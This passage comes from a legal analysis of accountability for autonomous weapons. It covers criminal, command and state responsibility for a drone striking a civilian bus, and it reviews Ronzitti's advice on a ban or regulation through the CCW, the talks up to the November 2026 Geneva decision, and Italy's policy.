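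The officer who planned the mission is easier to hold criminally responsible. If the officer knew that the software could not tell buses from trucks, and that buses used the road all day, a strike on a bus was bound to happen in the ordinary course of events, which probably satisfies Article 30. If the officer knew only that the software sometimes confused the two, the officer was reckless, and the ICC would probably acquit. The ICRC insists that the people who plan and decide on attacks remain accountable for judging whether the attacks are lawful, but a wrong judgement is not automatically a crime.

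The programmer may have trained the software years earlier without knowing where the army would use it. Unless the programmer wanted the software to strike civilians, the programmer lacks intent. The ICC convicts people of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Causation is also hard to prove, because the error may have started with somebody who mislabelled training images. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, and warns that this test may be impossible to apply to opaque AI.

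The ICC tries only natural persons, so it can try the manufacturer's executives but not the company itself. A civil claim against the company in a national court is more realistic. But Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), points out that claimants may be unable to obtain the evidence if the system's design and training data are classified.

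A malfunction does not change the analysis much. If nobody knew of the defect, nobody had the necessary intent, but an officer who kept using the drone after reading a report of the defect was at least reckless.

Meloni and Signorato (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Challenges for Judicial Cooperation*, find that Italy has no specific criminal rules on autonomous weapons. Although Italian criminal law reaches far beyond the country's borders, its rules of procedure do not. A prosecutor in Rome might therefore be able to charge someone over the bus but have no direct means of collecting the drone's data abroad.

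### The commander

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that other people commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who has effective control over forces that commit a crime. The commander is liable if he or she knew or should have known about it and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

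Article 86 of Additional Protocol I similarly provides that a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who had information that should have led them to expect it and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent or punish it. Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches.

Command responsibility looks promising for the bus because "should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. Mako argues that a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects could be liable for war crimes on this basis. But earlier in the same article, he writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it presupposes control over subordinates.

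His earlier view fits the treaties better. Article 28 covers crimes by "forces" and Article 86 covers breaches by a "subordinate", and both terms refer to people. Command responsibility also requires an underlying crime, and a robot may be unable to commit one because it has no guilty mind, as the blog Rethinking SLIC notes. If the operator made an honest mistake about the bus, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The doctrine would apply if the operator had deliberately sent the drone to attack buses and the commander had ignored warnings. A commander who personally ordered the mission could face charges for the attack itself, but the prosecutor would then have to meet the stricter standard of Article 30.

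Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to close the gap by recognising "digital subordinates". They write about AI systems that help people choose targets, but the idea would suit autonomous weapons at least as well. But a court could then convict a commander of a war crime for negligence when no human had committed the underlying crime. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. States should make a change of this size by amending the Statute.

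### How large the gap is

Some governments and scholars think existing law is adequate because it applies to the people who deploy the weapon. Ronzitti reports the American view that those who decide to use the weapon must judge, on the information available, whether that use is lawful. According to Bo's summary, Heller accepts that some mistakes leave nobody guilty but replies that this already happens with human soldiers. Heller thinks this gap in responsibility matters only if machines widen it, and expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

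On the other side, the German research institute GIGA (2026) describes an "accountability void" in which programmers cannot predict how a learning system will develop, commanders do not understand how it reaches its decisions, and manufacturers may know little about the battlefield. GIGA concludes that nobody understands or controls the weapon well enough to be culpable.

That conclusion is too broad. An officer who knows that a drone will hit buses is guilty however many programmers worked on it, and can learn this from a test report without understanding the software. GIGA's argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning after launch, because their behavior may no longer match the test report.

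Bo rightly replies to Heller's comparison that there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, so nobody can say whether machines make the gap larger. The errors also differ in scale, because a software flaw is present in every copy of the drone, while one soldier's misjudgement usually affects one attack.

Repetition does make the flaw easier to foresee, though. Once the first attack on a bus has been properly investigated, an officer who sends the same drone down a similar road can no longer claim ignorance of the flaw. Bo and colleagues suggest that the digital logs of autonomous weapons might help such investigations. But an army that prefers not to investigate also shields its officers from the knowledge that would make them culpable.

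Courts could also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents finding that pilots were still held responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A drone operator could likewise be blamed for errors caused by the training data. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so nobody knows whom courts will hold responsible.

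The gap in criminal law is therefore real but narrower than GIGA claims. It covers unforeseeable errors and recklessness, where somebody saw a risk and accepted it. It seems right that nobody goes to prison for unforeseeable errors, whether a person or a machine made them. The case for changing the law is much stronger for recklessness.

### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which lawyers widely accept as reflecting customary law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. In the bus example, attribution is easy because the army is an organ of the state. A private software company's conduct is attributable to the state only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or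 control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. The state may still be responsible for its own failure to review the weapon properly.

The breach is harder to establish, and Ronzitti's account of it is too simple. He says that a state must pay if it used the weapon contrary to the law, which leaves open whether the strike on the bus was unlawful. Additional Protocol I forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks. A reckless strike could still break the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The United States maintains that harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those due to malfunctions and unexpected outcomes.

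Mauri (2023), in *Chi uccide paga* ("Who Kills Pays"), examines reasonable mistakes most closely. Mauri, an international lawyer at Palermo, concludes that a state commits no wrongful act if its forces took proper precautions and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Governments tend to act on this view. The United States has repeatedly paid victims without admitting it broke the law, and the Pentagon called its drone strike on civilians in Kabul in August 2021 an "honest mistake".

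But an honest mistake at the moment of firing does not always clear the state of responsibility. Mauri discusses *McCann v. United Kingdom*, a 1995 European Court of Human Rights case. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot suspects who they wrongly believed were about to set off a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest but found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because of failings in how it organised the operation. Similarly, an inquiry into the bus could look at how the army tested the drone and chose the road, even if the operator did nothing wrong.

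The table applies these rules to four versions of the strike.

| What the planners knew | War crime at the ICC? | Breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone would hit buses on that road | Yes | Yes |
| The drone sometimes took buses for trucks | Probably not | Probably, as an indiscriminate attack or a failure of precautions |
| Nothing, but ordinary testing would have revealed the flaw | No | Probably, as a failure of precautions |
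| Nothing, and no reasonable check would have revealed the flaw | No | Disputed, but not on Mauri's view or the American one |

In principle, state responsibility fills much of the gap. But immunity is often an obstacle for victims who sue a foreign state, as Mako notes, and Mauri points out that the United States, China, Israel and Russia are outside the jurisdiction of the human rights courts that might hear a case like *McCann*. It can also be hard to distinguish the cases in the last two rows, because courts developed the test of honest belief for people, and a drone has no beliefs. Mauri argues that investigators would need to be able to query the system to find out whether it malfunctioned or produced a "false positive", a wrong match that nobody could have prevented.

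Mauri proposes a treaty under which the state pays for false positives even though it did nothing unlawful. The model is the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground. The precedent is not very encouraging, since the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada had asked for when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down there, and did not accept liability under the convention. Claims under the convention go through governments, so Mauri would add a way for victims themselves to obtain justice.

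Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a weapon is unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its consequences. Mauri replies that this gap in responsibility is not a reason to ban autonomous weapons, because states could fill it with compensation. Compensation is a good remedy for the families of the passengers, but it would not punish an officer who had read the test results and launched the drone anyway.

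## Whether to ban or regulate, and in which forum

When Ronzitti wrote, proposals from governments and campaigners ranged from a complete ban on autonomous weapons to no new rules. He goes through their positions one by one and gives his own advice only in the last two pages.

### The options on the table

Seven campaign groups, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, wanted a ban. They argued that states could already add a sixth protocol to the CCW prohibiting the development of these weapons, that an adequate definition existed, and that existing IHL was not enough. The best argument for a ban is that it can be adopted early, since a state gives up little by renouncing a weapon it doesn't have and a great deal once its army relies on it. But how much armed forces would have to give up depends on the definition. A ban using Human Rights Watch's definition would have taken almost nothing away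 from armies in 2018, while one using the ICRC's would outlaw shipboard missile defences, which no navy is going to give up.

A moratorium, which Christof Heyns proposed to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, would be milder than a ban. The Netherlands opposed even that, because civilian and military research overlap and a freeze on one could delay the other.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, put a legally binding instrument on its list of topics for the talks, along with ethics, state responsibility and the risk of an arms race. Such an instrument could ban the weapons or just limit how armies use them. Its main attraction is that a treaty still binds a state after a change of government. That matters most to countries that expect to face autonomous weapons without owning any, including many of the movement's members.

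France and Germany thought a treaty premature and proposed a political declaration. It would have affirmed that IHL fully applies and included their demands on human control and weapons reviews. Governments can adopt a declaration quickly, without ratification, and it may attract states that would refuse a treaty, but it is not legally binding.

The United States preferred to rely on existing law. The strongest argument for this is that the general rules on attacks already cover every weapon, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and need no definition of autonomy. A new treaty might also prohibit weapons that would have spared civilians. Ronzitti also reports a weaker argument, shared by the United Kingdom, that states cannot regulate weapons that do not exist, although states had done so in 1995.

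### The blinding-laser protocol as a model

In 1995 the CCW states adopted Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons, which people often cite as a ban on a weapon no one had yet used. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons saw it as a precedent. Their opponents called the comparison improper, because the protocol prohibits only lasers meant to blind people permanently and does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident, as a rangefinder might.

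Ronzitti asks whether a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons altogether or regulate their use. He suggests the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a possible model, since it bans one kind of laser weapon and not lasers in general. In this passage he calls it Protocol V, which actually deals with explosive remnants of war, although he correctly numbers it Protocol IV elsewhere. He also says that it covers weapons whose *only* purpose is to blind permanently, but it prohibits lasers specifically designed to do so "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by adding a second use.

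The opponents' objection is a good argument against a total ban but a weak one against a partial ban. Ronzitti's main difficulty is to say which autonomous weapons correspond to the blinding laser, and he does not try. The ICRC has since made the most developed proposal, which is very close to his model. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of an operation.

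The analogy is still imperfect. Permanent blindness is an injury that a doctor can recognise, whereas autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon. A software update could turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets people without any change an inspector could see from outside. States also gave up little of military value in 1995, but many armies now regard autonomy as a large advantage, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

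### Why Ronzitti wants to stay inside the CCW

Ronzitti advises against negotiating outside the CCW, the route governments took for cluster munitions. He argues that the technologically advanced states might not ratify the resulting treaty, which would have little effect without them. The governmental experts agreed in 2017 that the CCW was the right forum, partly because it balances humanitarian concerns against military needs.

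As Ronzitti describes the procedure, a state party proposes a conference to negotiate a new protocol, with the agreement of at least 18 parties. The conference adopts the protocol, which enters into force six months after 20 states have ratified it. It binds only the states that accept it.

The first step is harder than he suggests. Article 8 of the convention requires a majority of the parties, and that majority must include at least 18. The convention now has 128 parties, so a request needs support from 65 of them.

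The larger obstacle is that CCW conferences decide by consensus, so any party can veto a decision. Ronzitti mentions in a parenthesis that the conference should decide this way, though he adds that this is not a permanent rule. His closest reply to the veto problem is his argument about effectiveness, that it is better to wait for a text the powerful states can accept than to adopt one they will ignore.

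The record on cluster munitions supports him only in part. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 2008 convention. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, the United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom joined, and none of them is technologically backward. The parties have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, and they still meet. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) includes their autumn meeting in Laos among the season's main disarmament meetings.

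Ronzitti also leaves out the CCW's failed negotiations on cluster munitions. Its members, including the United States and Russia, tried to negotiate their own protocol and gave up in 2011. A CCW protocol that included every major power was therefore never really an alternative to the 2008 convention.

Ronzitti overlooks a third forum, the UN General Assembly, where all states take part and a majority can decide. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. China joined seven years later, but the United States signed without ratifying and Russia stayed out. Going through the Assembly therefore does not solve the problem of absent powers either, but it does prevent a few governments from blocking a treaty's adoption.

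### Eight years of talks

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed something like the Franco-German declaration, a set of eleven guiding principles that are not legally binding. In 2023 they gave the governmental experts a new mandate to draft by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN 2025).

Some governments were losing patience by then, and in the same year they took the subject to the General Assembly. According to the UN record of the committee debate, one delegation objected that the draft resolution would undermine the experts' group, which it called "the only and best forum". In December 2024 the Assembly's resolution 79/62 set up open consultations in New York. In a briefing to those consultations, published by the Government of the Netherlands, the group's Dutch chair said that the experts had a three-year mandate for the first time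 and had been asked to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

They did not finish by then, but support for a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that the chair planned to skip general debate in the 2026 sessions and go through the text box by box, and urged delegations not to bring new ideas. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, and the chair presented it to the UN committee preparing the November review conference.

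The fullest account of that report and of the conference decision is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No Agreement to Open Negotiations on Binding Rules"), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents. The experts agreed that states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop them where feasible, but they did not agree on any ban. The ICRC complained that they had mostly restated general principles, and that the text no longer included a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

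On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote supports Ronzitti's concern, since several of the states whose absence he feared would probably have stayed out of a treaty. It also supports his critics, because there seem to be enough votes to convene a conference. Only 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote in favour, so even if all 30 belong to the CCW, more than 90 of its parties supported negotiations, well above the 65 needed for a formal request under Article 8. However, a vote for a resolution is not such a request, and a conference convened on this basis would still have to settle whether it could decide anything by majority.

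### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November with several proposed mandates. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed two years. The United States proposed a non-binding document, saying that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

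| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The governments' positions had changed considerably since 2017. France and Germany had once thought a treaty premature, but in October they were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States was now asking for a non-binding text similar to the one France and Germany had abandoned. By the middle of the conference, the pro-treaty coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of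 a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or its rules of procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so the account is partisan, though its main points match the news agencies' reports. Supporters of a treaty first offered a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions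 was gone.

Under the final decision, the experts have until 2028 to write an instrument that explains how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They must do all this by consensus. Their first session begins on 1 March 2027.

This mandate is some progress because it covers the instrument itself, whereas the previous one covered only the elements of an instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it might also be seen as falling short. Farge (2026) wrote in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that Russia's opposition had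 weakened the outcome. The experts' discussions have lasted for years, as Ronzitti warned they could.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now turn to another forum. 日本時事新聞 argues the opposite from Japan's point of view, and its case is almost exactly Ronzitti's. It holds that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons. This is a serious argument for a country in Japan's position, but a less persuasive reason for every state to wait, since Russia and the United States can use the same veto in 2028 and every year after.

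Ronzitti's advice to try the CCW first is weak because it sets no end date. It was sensible in 2018, when the governmental experts had held only one meeting. Eight years later, staying there does more harm than he allowed for, because armies are acquiring the weapons while the diplomats talk, and will soon find them harder to give up. A separate treaty would not restrain Russia, but it could bind dozens of armies and the companies that supply them, and it could include the prohibitions dropped from the text in Geneva. The 2028 report is a natural deadline. If the experts do not recommend a protocol by then, states will have little left to lose by negotiating elsewhere.

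### Ronzitti's advice to Italy

Ronzitti is blunter about Italy, his own country, than about anyone else. Italy had given only "generic" support to regulation. Italian experts attended the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016, but none took part as a governmental expert in 2017, and Italy submitted no working paper, unlike other EU members. It also missed specialist conferences at the US Naval War College and at Chatham House, the London think tank. In 2016 it favoured rules based on meaningful human control and called a complete ban premature.

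Italy otherwise followed the European Union, whose position Ronzitti describes as practically a non-position. The European Parliament had called in 2014 for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The Council, which represents the member governments, had said only that international law must govern the weapons and that the talks should continue. This split continued after his study. The Parliament repeated its call for a binding ban in September 2018, but the EU's 2024 AI Act exempts military systems.

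Ronzitti wanted Italy to take a more active part and develop a national doctrine on autonomous weapons, involving the defence ministry and other departments. He also wanted industry to have a role, so that the debate would not hinder civilian robotics. That worry was common in 2017, but it looks exaggerated if the treaty follows his own model, Protocol IV, which restricts a kind of laser weapon and has not stopped eye surgeons from using lasers. Involving industry also carries a risk he does not mention, since some of the companies with relevant expertise may want to sell the weapons.

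Finally, Ronzitti suggested that parliament press the government by resuming earlier efforts. He reports that on 6 December 2017 parliament approved a motion by the deputy Maria Chiara Carrozza and others, which sought an international moratorium on developing autonomous weapons and a ban on developing and selling them within Italy. This goes well beyond a protocol that follows the laser model, and is hard to reconcile with his concern for industry. Perhaps he valued the motion more for the attention it could attract than for its contents.

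Italy has since done much of what Ronzitti asked on diplomacy. It was among the 50 states that sought a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, and Cavalli (2026), in *Killer robot, l'Italia favorevole a un trattato bloccato da Usa e Russia*, counts it among 95 countries asking for a treaty. The government, which once offered generic support, now wants binding rules negotiated in the forum he recommended.

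Italy has made less progress at home, where Meloni and Signorato found that it still had no specific criminal rules on autonomous weapons in 2025. Cavalli argues that the government need not wait for Geneva and could adopt amendments proposed by AVS, a green and left-wing opposition alliance. The general point is sound, since Russia cannot block Italian legislation as it can block a decision in Geneva. But a national ban would need the definition that Ronzitti called indispensable, and its drafters would have to decide whether it covered the Dardo guns on Italian warships.
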